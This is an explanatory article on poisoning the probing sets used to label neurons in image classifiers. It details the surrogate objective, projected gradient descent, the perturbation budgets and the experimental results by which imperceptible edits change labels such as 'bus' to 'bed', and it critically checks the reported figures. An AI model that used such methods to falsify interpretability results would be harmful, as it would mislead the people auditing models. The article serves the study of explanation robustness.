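# Poisoning the probing set: how imperceptible changes to a few inputs alter explanations of a neural network

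## How a probing set produces an explanation

Probing-set poisoning changes the explanation of a neural network without changing the network. Many explanation methods run a network on a collection of inputs, the probing set, and describe each internal component by the inputs that activate it, so anyone who can edit the collection can change the description. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) examined a network that classifies photographs of places, in which a standard method labelled one component "bus". After they altered fewer than 5% of the probing images by amounts too small to see, the same method labelled the unchanged component "bed".

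### Units and activations

A neural network for images is a stack of layers. The lowest layer receives the pixels, and each later layer computes a new array of numbers from the array produced by the layer below. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the array, and each filter produces its own grid of numbers, high where the input matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. The output of one filter is called a channel, and researchers in this field usually call a channel a unit, or neuron. The numbers in its grid are activations, and the whole grid for one picture is an activation map. The map is coarser than the picture, but each cell corresponds to a region of the picture, so the map shows where a unit is active and how strongly.

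Training adjusts a network's filters until its answers are good, and researchers have to find out afterwards what each unit responds to. Some units are fairly easy to interpret. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) cites one that detects table lamps, inside a network trained to classify places. A person can work out what a unit detects by looking through the pictures that activate it most, but a single layer of AlexNet, a small network by later standards, has 256 units, so researchers are interested in methods that write the labels automatically.

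All of these methods require images to show the network. These can be its training images, a purpose-built collection, or images held back from training.

### From images to a label

Srivastava and colleagues found that the main labelling methods share one procedure, which has three steps.

1. Set a threshold. Run every probing image through the network and collect all the activations of unit $i$, at every position in every image. Choose the threshold $T_i$ so that only a small fraction $\eta$ of these values lies above it.
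2. Mark the active regions. Stretch each activation map to the size of its image and mark every pixel where the stretched map reaches $T_i$. This gives a mask $M_i(x)$ for each image $x$, with 1 where the unit is strongly active and 0 elsewhere.
3. Choose a concept. Compare the masks with each concept $c$ on a list of candidates, using a similarity score, and keep the best: $c_i^* = \arg\max_c \, \mathrm{sim}(\{(x, M_i(x))\}, c)$.

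Every step depends on the probing set, though this is easy to overlook in the first. Because $\eta$ is fixed, the threshold moves with the unit's activations, and the unit marks roughly the same total area whatever the pictures contain. If the unit's activations fall in the pictures of buses, the threshold falls too, and the unit starts to mark regions in other pictures, including ones that nobody has altered.

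The third step has a different weakness, because it reports only the highest-scoring concept for each unit. The label doesn't show whether that concept scored far above the runner-up or only slightly above it. When the two scores are close, a small change in them can make the runner-up the new label.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, frame the problem still more generally, as a search for the concept with the highest similarity to a unit. The "unit" may also be a combination of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once). They also distinguish the similarity between unit and concept over all the images the network might receive, which a researcher wants to know, from the estimate of it that the probing set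 provides. Practitioners tend to confuse the two. The usual reason for trusting the estimate assumes that the probing images are independent random draws from that wider population, and images edited to change the score violate this assumption.

### Network Dissection and MILAN

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, was the first to label units automatically in this way, and it scores concepts by overlap. Its probing set is Broden, which merges several older collections in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and so on by hand. Most of the images have labels down to the pixel, and one pixel can carry several: a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each concept $c$, then, there is a human-made mask $L_c(x)$ to set beside the unit's own mask. The method uses $\eta = 0.005$, so only the top 0.5% of activations count, and the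 score is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{i,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that both masks cover, and the denominator counts those that at least one covers. For example, if a unit marks 10,000 pixels in all, buses cover 12,000 and they overlap on 3,000, the union is 19,000 and the score is about 0.16. If beds cover 15,000 pixels and share only 500 with the unit, "bed" scores about 0.02, so "bus" is a much better match. The score reaches 1 only if the masks coincide exactly, and real scores are far lower. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

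The labels are imperfect even when nobody has tampered with the probing set. Bau and colleagues tested only units that people could interpret consistently, and asked paid raters whether each label described most of the image regions that activated the unit most strongly. In the highest convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Part of the shortfall arises because the method can only choose concepts that Broden contains, so a unit that responds to something else will score badly or get the nearest available label.

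MILAN drops the fixed vocabulary. Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), and it produces phrases: one unit in a scene classifier responds to grass when there are animals near it, which no single Broden word would capture. MILAN first reduces the unit to its exemplars, the 15 probing images that activate it most, each with the active region highlighted. It then looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplar set $E_i$:

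$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E_i) = \log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is the probability that a person shown these regions would describe them as $d$. The second is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any unit at all, and subtracting it penalises descriptions that fit everything. For example, "objects" may well describe the 15 pictures, but it also describes most other units' pictures. Both probabilities come from models trained on descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 units in seven networks. MILAN gives the second term a weight of only 0.2, because the full penalty also discourages ordinary words like "the" and the output stops reading as English.

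Network Dissection adds up overlaps across the whole probing set, while MILAN ranks the whole set but bases its description on the 15 top-ranked pictures. In the MILAN version of the bus experiment, those 15 came from a set of 36,500.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled pictures. It uses CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture and a phrase match, to rate every probing image against every candidate word, then gives each unit the word whose ratings best fit the unit's activations across the set. More recent methods use generative models. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) shows a vision-language model the images that activate a unit most strongly beside similar images that barely activate it, and asks what differs. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes concepts, and each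 is tested on newly generated pictures. LINE depends less on a probing set, since it uses existing photographs only to draw up its first list of concepts.

### Concept vectors

Another family of methods works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from a concept, say "striped", and asks how the network represents it. The answer is a concept vector, a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Write $a(x)$ for the list of all activations in the layer when the network sees $x$. In its simplest form the concept vector is the mean over $n$ examples with the concept minus the mean over $m$ examples without it:

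$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a(x_j^{+}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a(x_k^{-})$$

In a layer with two units, if activations average (3, 1) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for other pictures, the vector for "striped" is the difference, (2, 0), which points along the first unit.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept vectors, which they called concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) presents the difference of means as a simpler alternative to that classifier. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, call it a common approach in work on language models, and *ConEx* (2026) applies it to image models on the grounds that it withstands perturbations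 better than a classifier does. That may well be right for errors that scatter in all directions, because they partly cancel in the average, but errors don't cancel if someone pushes many of the examples the same way.

Here the examples serve as the probing set, and there may be very few of them. Kim and colleagues describe experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine. In a set of that size, shifting the activations of three pictures by some amount moves the set's mean by a tenth of that amount. The vector therefore changes gradually, unlike a label, which changes only when another concept scores higher than the current one.

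### How small a change, and how to find it

Claims that an edit is imperceptible nearly always rest on a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each value move by at most two steps. Srivastava and colleagues mostly used budgets between 2/255 and 6/255. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and an attacker will normally change nearly all of them. It also doesn't measure what people can see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it as a stand-in for visual similarity and call for fuller notions of similarity in later work.

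Within the budget, the attacker has to find the right changes, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a quantity to push up or down, such as a unit's activation on pictures of buses. The gradient of that quantity gives, for every pixel value in the picture, the direction in which a tiny change would help. The attacker moves every value one small step in its helpful direction, pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues write one step, for a quantity $L$ that the attacker wants to raise, as

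$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the direction of each change, and $\Pi$ is the pulling back, which gives the method its "projected".

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values. Projected gradient descent changes them all in the direction that helps the attack, so the effects add up. With random noise, some changes help and others hinder, so most of the effect cancels.

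Mądry and colleagues restarted the method from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. They were trying to increase a classifier's error, so the result applies to unit activations only by analogy. Computing the gradients requires a copy of the network, or of one similar enough to stand in for it.

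### Four things an attacker might alter

Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns other targets, and the vocabulary overlaps confusingly.

| What the attacker alters | Does the model change? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, when someone trains on the data | The model's behaviour, and perhaps its explanations |
| Model weights | Yes, directly | The model's behaviour, its explanations, or both |
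| The single input under explanation | No | The explanation of that one input |
| The probing set | No | The description of any unit or concept that someone derives from the set |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data and model poisoning as control over the model's parameters. It defines evasion as tampering with an input after training to cause a wrong prediction. Changing the probing set fits none of these definitions, because the model isn't trained on that set and nobody needs its predictions for it. Srivastava and colleagues nonetheless call their attack data poisoning. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses the term both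 for changes to training data and for changes to the data that an explanation method receives, but lists the two separately and labels the first "in training".

The single-input attack is the easiest to confuse with probing-set poisoning because it also leaves the model unchanged and often uses the same small perturbations. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, $f$ is the model and $g$ the explanation. The attacker replaces one input $x$ with a near-copy $x'$ so that $f(x) \approx f(x')$ while $g(f, x)$ and $g(f, x')$ differ. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), altered text changed the concepts that an autoencoder detected, although the language model's own activations still largely preserved the subject of the text. This attack affects only the explanation of the altered input, whereas a poisoned probing set $X'$ changes $g(f,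 X)$, which people read as a statement about the model in general.

If an attacker has tampered with the training data or weights, a strange label may be accurate, because the unit may have come to respond to something strange. Poisoning the probing set leaves the model unchanged, so the unit responds to every clean image exactly as before. Tests of the model on clean images will therefore not detect the attack, but running the labelling method again on the original images restores the old label.

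## How the attack on unit labels works

An attacker who wants a different label and as little visible damage as possible would look for the smallest change to the probing images that makes the labelling method return another word. Srivastava and colleagues start from this problem. Write $x_j$ for the $j$-th probing image and $\delta_j$ for the change to it. The ideal attack on unit $i$ then solves

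$$\min_{\{\delta_j\}} \; \max_j \|\delta_j\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i^*(\{x_j + \delta_j\}) \neq c_i^*(\{x_j\})$$

with every altered pixel value still between 0 and 1. The expression $\|\delta_j\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value in image $j$, so the attacker is minimising the largest change anywhere in the set.

Srivastava and colleagues say this is hard because a network's activations are a non-convex function of the pixels. The function has many separate dips, and a search that only moves downhill may stop in a shallow one. This is true, but it can't be the main difficulty, because the problem they solve instead is also non-convex. Mądry and colleagues also got tightly clustered results from their restarts, which suggests that it matters little which dip the search ends in.

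The constraint is probably the larger obstacle. A label is a word, and a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves it unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The constraint also ties all the images together, since the threshold and the scores depend on the whole set. A set of 63,296 colour images, each 224 pixels square, has about 9.5 billion pixel values, and solving the ideal problem means choosing all of them at once.

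The same difficulty arose earlier in research on ordinary adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount how Szegedy and colleagues first looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier assign an image to a chosen class, then replaced the requirement on the class with a smooth penalty, which an optimiser can reduce step by step. The attacks on text in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* also use gradients from a smooth stand-in, with a final check against the real measure.

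### The surrogate objective

The surrogate that Srivastava and colleagues use, meaning the easier problem they solve in place of the ideal one, rests on the unit's mean activation over the pixels that show a concept:

$$\mathrm{act}_{i,c}(x) = \frac{\sum_k A_i(x)_k \, L_c(x)_k}{\sum_k L_c(x)_k}$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is the activation map stretched to the size of the image, $L_c(x)$ is the mask that is 1 wherever the concept appears, and $k$ runs over the pixels. If a bus covers four pixels with activations 9, 8, 6 and 5, the mean is 7. The formula does not apply a threshold or pick the highest-scoring concept, so a small change to the picture produces a small change in the mean, and the gradient is informative.

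The attacker picks a target concept $t$ and solves, for each image to be poisoned,

$$\min_{\delta_j} \; \mathrm{act}_{i,c_i^*}(x_j + \delta_j) - \mathrm{act}_{i,t}(x_j + \delta_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term lowers the unit's activation on the current concept, and the second, which has a minus sign, raises it on the target concept. Few pictures contain both a bus and a bed. When a picture lacks one of them, the mean for that concept is undefined because its denominator is zero, so presumably only the other term applies. In that case, the attack makes the unit respond less to pictures of buses and more to pictures of beds.

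In practice the attack has four steps.

1. Run the labelling method on the clean probing set to learn the unit's current label.
2. Choose a target concept and collect the images that show the current concept or the target.
3. Run projected gradient descent on each of these images separately, within the budget $\epsilon$.
4. Put the altered images back and let the labelling method run as usual.

The images no longer depend on each other, so the attacker can process them one after another. Srivastava and colleagues needed a single gaming graphics card. The attacker now sets the budget beforehand and has to try several to find the smallest that works. Changing the "bus" unit's label to "bed" required a budget of 3/255, while changing it to "food" required 5/255.

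The surrogate is only loosely connected to the label. Suppose the threshold is 8 and the attack lowers the two weaker bus pixels from 6 and 5 to 1 each. The mean falls from 7 to 4.75, but the same two pixels still reach the threshold, so the mask does not change. The objective also has no term for any third concept. If the unit's activation rises on beds and on the pillows and lamps around them, pillow or lamp may become the label instead of bed, which counts as a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted one. Carlini and Wagner compared several objectives for ordinary adversarial examples and found that the choice can make a dramatic difference, so another objective might succeed where this surrogate fails to change a label.

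The looseness helps the attacker, who doesn't need to know which similarity score the labelling method uses. Besides intersection over union, Yan and colleagues list accuracy, precision, recall and several others. Broadly, these scores improve for a concept when the unit is more active where the concept appears and less active elsewhere, and optimising the surrogate shifts the unit's activity in that direction.

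The second term matters even to an attacker who doesn't care what the new label is. Srivastava and colleagues tried using only the first term, which suppresses the current concept. In the highest convolutional layer of their places network, at a budget of 4/255, this changed 54% of labels, while the full objective changed 96%. Their untargeted attack therefore also picks a target at random. An attacker with more time could try many targets and keep the easiest, which Carlini and Wagner call the best case for a targeted attack.

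### Where the masks come from

Both terms of the surrogate require masks. For the original Network Dissection, the attacker can take them from Broden. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the method that replaces the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, which predicts the concepts each pixel belongs to. The probing images can then be ordinary photographs, and an attacker can get masks for them by running the same kind of model.

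Sometimes there are no masks to take. MILAN doesn't use any, and a company that offers labelling as a service might keep its own private. For these cases Srivastava and colleagues reuse the activation masks of a clean run:

$$L_{c_i^*}(x) = M_i(x)$$

The attacker uses the pixels where the "bus" unit is strongly active in place of the pixels that show buses. To target the label "bed", the attacker uses the masks of another unit that received that label in the clean run.

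Replacing annotated masks with activation masks seems reasonable for the current concept, because the unit's label was based on the pixels where it is active. The substitute is cruder for the target concept. For example, Bau and colleagues (2020) examined a unit that responds to airplanes. A simple threshold on its activation separates airplane pictures from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, but its mask matches the outlines of airplanes with an intersection over union of only 0.09. An attacker who used that mask to find airplanes would miss much of each one or include a lot of sky and runway. As one would expect, the attack still works with activation masks, but less often than with annotated ones.

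An attacker who borrows masks can also target only concepts that some unit already has as its label. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues scored each unit against 1,825 concepts, and the 512 units of the highest convolutional layer matched 93 of them, or about 5% (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). The real choice is somewhat wider, because this count excludes weak matches and units in other layers add more concepts. The restriction is serious for an attacker who needs one particular false label, but it hardly affects one who wants to hide that a unit responds to, say, skin colour, since almost any harmless label will do.

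### Why a few images are enough

It may seem odd that altering 4% of a collection can overturn a label computed from all of it. The explanation lies in the small, fixed fraction of activations that count. At the 0.5% that Bau and colleagues chose for the original Network Dissection, the active area in a set of 63,296 images is about as large as 316 whole images, and the label depends on where it falls. (The figure is approximate, because the method sets the threshold on the coarse activation maps and only then stretches them.)

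To change a unit's label from "bus" to "bed", Srivastava and colleagues poisoned 2,532 images, whose total area is eight times the area the unit marks as active. The poisoned images could in principle contain all of that active area, and the other 60,764 images would then contribute nothing to the overlap. The attack can use only pixels that show beds, but there may be plenty of them. If half of the poisoned images showed a bed, and the bed filled a quarter of each of those images, the bed pixels would about equal the whole active area.

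The attacker has to alter more images when the two concepts are more common. An object in Broden appears in 491 images on average, so a typical pair of objects involves around 1,000 images, or 1.6% of the set. Most concepts appear in fewer than 5% of the images, which is why Srivastava and colleagues could keep the poisoned fraction below 10%. Colours are an exception because the average colour appears in 59,250 images, nearly the whole set. An attacker targeting a colour would have to alter almost every image or settle for altering only some of the images that contain it.

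Images that show neither concept and don't activate the unit don't affect the score, however many there are. Yan and colleagues make the same observation about sampling error, noting that the effective sample size for intersection over union is the size of the union, which is a small part of the probing set when the concept is rare. The 2020 version of Network Dissection uses a higher threshold fraction, 1%, which makes the attacker's task somewhat harder. In a set of 63,296 images, the active area would double to the area of about 633 images, and 2,532 poisoned images would have four times that area.

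Methods based on exemplars depend on even fewer images. Raising 15 pictures of beds above every other picture in the set would replace all of MILAN's exemplars for a unit, if the budget allowed it. Suppressing the pictures of buses is harder, because when one drops out of the top 15, the next in the ranking replaces it and is probably another bus. Srivastava and colleagues poisoned 800 of 36,500 images to make MILAN produce the label "beds".

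Poisoning more images doesn't always make the attack on MILAN more effective. In an appendix, Srivastava and colleagues vary the number of poisoned images for the same unit and find that the description first approaches the target, then moves far away from it beyond about 400 images. They think the extra images disturb the unit's activations on unrelated concepts. The result is hard to reconcile with their success with 800 images in the main experiment, and together the two suggest that the number needs tuning for each case.

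### A worked example

Let $A$ be the unit's active area, $C$ the area that a concept covers and $I$ their overlap, all measured in images' worth of pixels. Intersection over union is then $I / (A + C - I)$. The threshold rule fixes $A$ at 316 and the contents of the pictures fix $C$, so the attacker can change only $I$. Suppose, for illustration, that buses cover 400 images' worth of pixels and beds 600, and that no pixel shows both.

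| | Overlap with buses | "Bus" score | Overlap with beds | "Bed" score | Active area elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 90 | 0.144 | 20 | 0.022 | 206 |
| After the attack | 40 | 0.059 | 150 | 0.196 | 126 |

Before the attack, for example, the "bus" score is 90 / (316 + 400 − 90), or 0.144, which is the highest by a wide margin. After the attack, "bed" has the highest score by a similar margin.

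The overlap with beds has grown by 130, of which 50 came from buses and 80 from other things, some of them in pictures the attacker did not change. This happens because the attack makes many bed pixels strongly active, which raises the threshold, and weakly active pixels throughout the probing set then drop out of the masks. The area that moved is about 0.2% of the probing set. The unit's total active area has not changed, so checking that total would not reveal the attack.

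A little algebra shows how much overlap the target needs. Set the "bed" score above the "bus" score and multiply out, and the product of the two overlaps cancels. "Bed" wins when

$$\frac{I_{\mathrm{bed}}}{A + C_{\mathrm{bed}}} > \frac{I_{\mathrm{bus}}}{A + C_{\mathrm{bus}}}$$

With these areas, the overlap with beds has to be more than 916/716, or about 1.28, times the overlap with buses. If the attacker left the bus overlap at 90, the bed overlap would have to be more than 115. With the bus overlap down to 40, a bed overlap of a little over 51 is enough, so the attack in the table went much further than it had to.

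The same numbers suggest why suppression alone is much weaker. If the overlap with buses falls to 40 and the freed area scatters over concepts such as walls, trees and cars, "bus" still scores 0.059 and "bed" stays near 0.022. The label changes only if a third concept scores above 0.059.

Smaller target concepts need less overlap in absolute terms. If a concept covers only 100 images' worth of pixels, an overlap of about 23 would beat a "bus" overlap of 40. But the attack would then have to make the unit strongly active on nearly a quarter of the concept's pixels, within the same small budget. Whether a small target is easier in practice has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be determined from the formula.

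In the real experiment, the scores changed in much the same way. "Bus" began with a score of 0.15. At a budget of 2/255, its score had dropped to 0.10, but it was still the label, so someone reading only the labels would have seen no change. At 3/255, "bed" became the label with a score of 0.17.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs write access to the probing images and either the network or a substitute for it. Srivastava and colleagues computed the changes using the same publicly available networks whose labels they attacked. Carlini and Wagner also assume full access to the network for ordinary adversarial examples. They defend this assumption by citing earlier work in which attackers who could only query a model trained a substitute, attacked it, and found that the attack also worked on the original model.

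That defence is weaker for unit labels. Two classifiers trained for the same task both have an output for, say, "bus station", so an attacker knows which output of the substitute to use. Hidden units have no such built-in correspondence. Unit 191 of the substitute may respond to something quite different from unit 191 of the original, and the substitute may have no single unit that responds to the same thing as the original's. *Convergent Learning* (2015) studies whether the units of separately trained networks can be matched one to one. It reports that a few units of one network can help to predict the activations of another, which suggests a correspondence between small groups of units. An attacker might have to find such a group and then attack all of it.

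Work on concept vectors gives some reason to think an attacker could compute the changes on a substitute network. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) found that changes computed on one network also affected two others of different design. But their attack moves the activations of a whole layer, so it doesn't depend on finding one particular unit. Srivastava and colleagues had access to the target network, so their results don't show how well an attack on unit labels would work with a substitute.

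The attacker must also decide in advance which unit to change. They can easily find one with an embarrassing label by running the labelling method on the unaltered images. But the objective covers only one unit, and the layer in the bus example has 512. The altered images will also change the other units' activations, which the objective does not control, and may change some of their labels. An attacker could add terms for several units, or terms that hold the rest steady. These terms would all have to share the same budget, and where two units respond to the same images, the changes that help with one may undo the changes that help with the other.

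## Experiments on unit labels in image models

Almost all the direct evidence that poisoning changes unit labels comes from the 2023 experiments of Srivastava and colleagues. They attacked VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on Places365 to classify places, and ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on ImageNet to classify objects. Both designs were old by 2023, but the papers on Network Dissection and MILAN had used them. Network Dissection probed the networks with Broden, and MILAN probed them with validation pictures from each network's own dataset. In every experiment, Srivastava and colleagues labelled the units, altered the images, labelled the units again and counted how many labels had changed.

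### Random noise

The first experiment tested random noise, which could get into a probing set by accident. It added Gaussian noise to every image, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, this changed 6% of Network Dissection's labels and 28.7% of MILAN's descriptions. The paper's abstract gives only the second figure, rounded down to 28%, and leaves out that it applies only to MILAN.

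The percentages of changed labels in that layer, with noise on every image, were as follows.

| Standard deviation | Network Dissection, Gaussian noise | Network Dissection, Bernoulli noise | MILAN, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 12.5% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 21.7% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.6% | 41.8% |

Bernoulli noise has only two possible values, so it presumably moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It did more damage than Gaussian noise at every level above 0.01.

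MILAN is much more sensitive than Network Dissection to light noise. One likely reason is that it describes only 15 exemplars, and a little noise can reorder the top of a ranking without much affecting a total over 63,296 images. MILAN's description model also receives the noisy pictures, so noise may change how it describes the same 15 pictures. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The results for partly noisy sets are consistent with the second explanation, though they don't prove it. Adding noise of 0.02 to 80% of the images changed 18.6% of MILAN's descriptions, and adding it to every image changed 28.7%. Perhaps a few clean exemplars are enough to keep a description stable. For Network Dissection, the same step from 80% to all of the images raised the share of changed labels only from 4.9% to 6.1%.

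Noise had less effect on lower layers. Srivastava and colleagues found that none of Network Dissection's labels changed in the two lowest layers they tested. In the middle of the network, Gaussian noise changed fewer than 1% of the labels, even at 0.05.

### Designed changes

The designed attack changed far more labels while altering far fewer images. It changed 96% of the labels tested in VGG16's last convolutional layer by altering less than 10% of Broden, at a budget of 4/255. When the attack had to produce a specific new label, its success rate was 49%. The table gives the manipulation rates for Network Dissection in every layer tested.

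| Layer | Any new label: 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Chosen label: 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 2nd | 48% | 52% | 55% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| VGG16, 4th | 4% | 22% | 39% | – | – | – |
| VGG16, 7th | 35% | 58% | 67% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| VGG16, 10th | 57% | 96% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 47% |
| VGG16, 13th (last) | 71% | 96% | 96% | 8% | 49% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, 1st stage | 16% | 76% | 88% | 10% | 21% | 32% |
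| ResNet-50, 2nd stage | 29% | 85% | 92% | 2% | 20% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, 3rd stage | 75% | 99% | 99% | 4% | 28% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, 4th stage | 79% | 99% | 99% | 3% | 23% | 32% |

Random noise of a similar size changes far fewer labels. Srivastava and colleagues compared the attack with Bernoulli noise at 6/255, choosing Bernoulli noise because it was the most damaging kind. Based on the noise table, noise of that size should change between 12.5% and 22% of labels in the last layer of VGG16, while the attack changed 96%. The direction of the changes to the inputs must therefore account for most of the effect.

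The targeted results are weaker than the paper's summary of them. Srivastava and colleagues report a success rate above 50% "in higher layers" at 6/255, but only one of the eight layers with targeted results, the last in VGG16, passes 50%. At 2/255 the attacker almost never gets the label they want. Srivastava and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the targets. The choice probably matters, since some concepts are much easier to reach from a given unit than others.

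The targeted attack changed the label of a unit in VGG16's last layer from "bus" to "bed" fairly easily, with a budget of only 3/255 under both labelling methods. In another published example, a unit's label changed from "pot" to "stove", also at 3/255. The original label's score was only 0.07, about half that of the "bus" unit, and "stove" scored 0.10. These examples show what the attack can do, but about half the attempts to produce a chosen label in VGG16's last layer failed even at 4/255.

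#### Layers and kinds of concept

Units near the top of a network are easier to relabel than units near the bottom, plausibly because they respond to larger areas of the image. VGG16's convolutional filters are all 3 by 3, so a unit in the second layer depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 colour values. A unit in the last convolutional layer depends on 196 by 196 pixels, or about 115,000 values. The attack relies on the combined effect of many small changes, and a unit in the second layer has very few input values to change.

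The trend isn't perfectly regular. At 2/255, the attack changed 48% of labels in VGG16's second layer but only 4% in the fourth. The fourth-layer figures appear only in the paper's appendix, and the main text doesn't discuss the reversal. Random noise changed no labels in either layer, so the second layer's labels can't be generally unstable.

The attack's success also varied with the type of concept. In an untargeted test on VGG16, it succeeded for every unit labelled with an object, a part of an object, a scene or a material, and failed only for units labelled with colours or textures. Part of the reason may be that colours appear in nearly every Broden image, while the attacker altered fewer than 10% of the images. But units that respond to colours and textures also tend to be in the lower layers, so the experiment can't show whether their position or the type of concept protects them.

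#### Aiming at a random target

The full attack, which aims at a random target, worked better than suppression alone in VGG16's last layer and in the four other layers where Srivastava and colleagues compared the two. In the lowest two layers, suppression alone changed no labels at any budget, while the full attack changed up to 55% and 39%. In the tenth layer, suppression changed 54% of labels at a budget of 2/255 and the full attack changed 57%. At 4/255, suppression still changed 54%, while the full attack changed 96%.

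The suppression figures were probably calculated from very few units. In the top two layers they are all multiples of one thirteenth (53.85% is 7/13, for example), so the comparison at 4/255 in the last layer may be 7 of 13 units against 49 of 51. That gap is still too large to attribute to chance. MILAN's descriptions also generally changed more when the attack had a target.

The attack depends on good masks too. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Broden's annotations with masks from a clean run, it changed at most 46% of labels in the last layer, even at 6/255. (The main text gives this result as more than 60%, but the appendix table it refers to has no figure above 46%.)

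### When a MILAN description counts as changed

Network Dissection returns a word from a fixed list, so a change of label is obvious. MILAN produces phrases, and "vehicle windows" may become "car windows" without any real change in meaning. Srivastava and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the old and new descriptions with a score based on BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. The score matches each word in either phrase with the closest word in the other, then combines the results into one number, which is 1 for identical phrases.

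A description counted as changed if its similarity score against the original was 0.642 or less. To find this cutoff, the researchers drew 500 random pairs of clean and altered descriptions and judged by hand whether each pair meant the same thing. They then chose the value at which pairs wrongly counted as changed were as common as pairs wrongly counted as unchanged.

| Clean description | After the attack | Score | Counted as changed? |
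|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle windows | car windows | 0.942 | No |
| doors | wall | 0.858 | No |
| the top of round objects | circular shaped objects | 0.659 | No |
| containers | circular object | 0.638 | Yes |
| blue areas in pictures | blue skies | 0.552 | Yes |
| a table | body parts | 0.45 | Yes |
| birds | human faces | 0.27 | Yes |

The cutoff gets the clear cases right, but a person might well disagree with it on some of the others. For example, "doors" and "wall" are different things, and "blue skies" could be a reasonable description of a unit that responds to blue areas.

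Balancing the errors keeps the total accurate even when some pairs are misclassified, because each false alarm cancels a miss. But this works only for a mixture of pairs like the 500 in the sample. With very light noise, most descriptions presumably keep their meaning, so there are more chances for a false alarm than for a miss, and the cutoff will tend to overcount changes in meaning. The 18.4% for noise of 0.01 may therefore be too high, but it is hard to say by how much because the paper gives no error rate for the cutoff.

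The average scores don't depend on the cutoff, and they show the same general pattern. In the last layer of VGG16, the average was 0.74 with noise of 0.05 on every image and 0.46 under the designed attack at 4/255, which altered 800 of the 36,500 images. In the second layer, the average under the attack was 0.89. In the last stage of ResNet-50, it was 0.41 at 2/255 and didn't fall further with larger budgets, perhaps because two unrelated short phrases score about that much.

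Targeted attacks on MILAN are harder. An attack succeeds only if the new description scores above 0.642 when compared with the one the attacker wanted, and Srivastava and colleagues achieved this for at most 40% of units in VGG16.

### One unit at a time

In their abstract, Srivastava and colleagues write that their algorithm can manipulate the explanations of more than 80% of neurons by poisoning less than 10% of the probing data. The 80% is the share of separate attacks that succeeded. The objective concerns a single unit, with its own current label and its own target, so each unit in the count gets its own set of altered images. The experiments don't show that one poisoned collection can give most of the network false labels.

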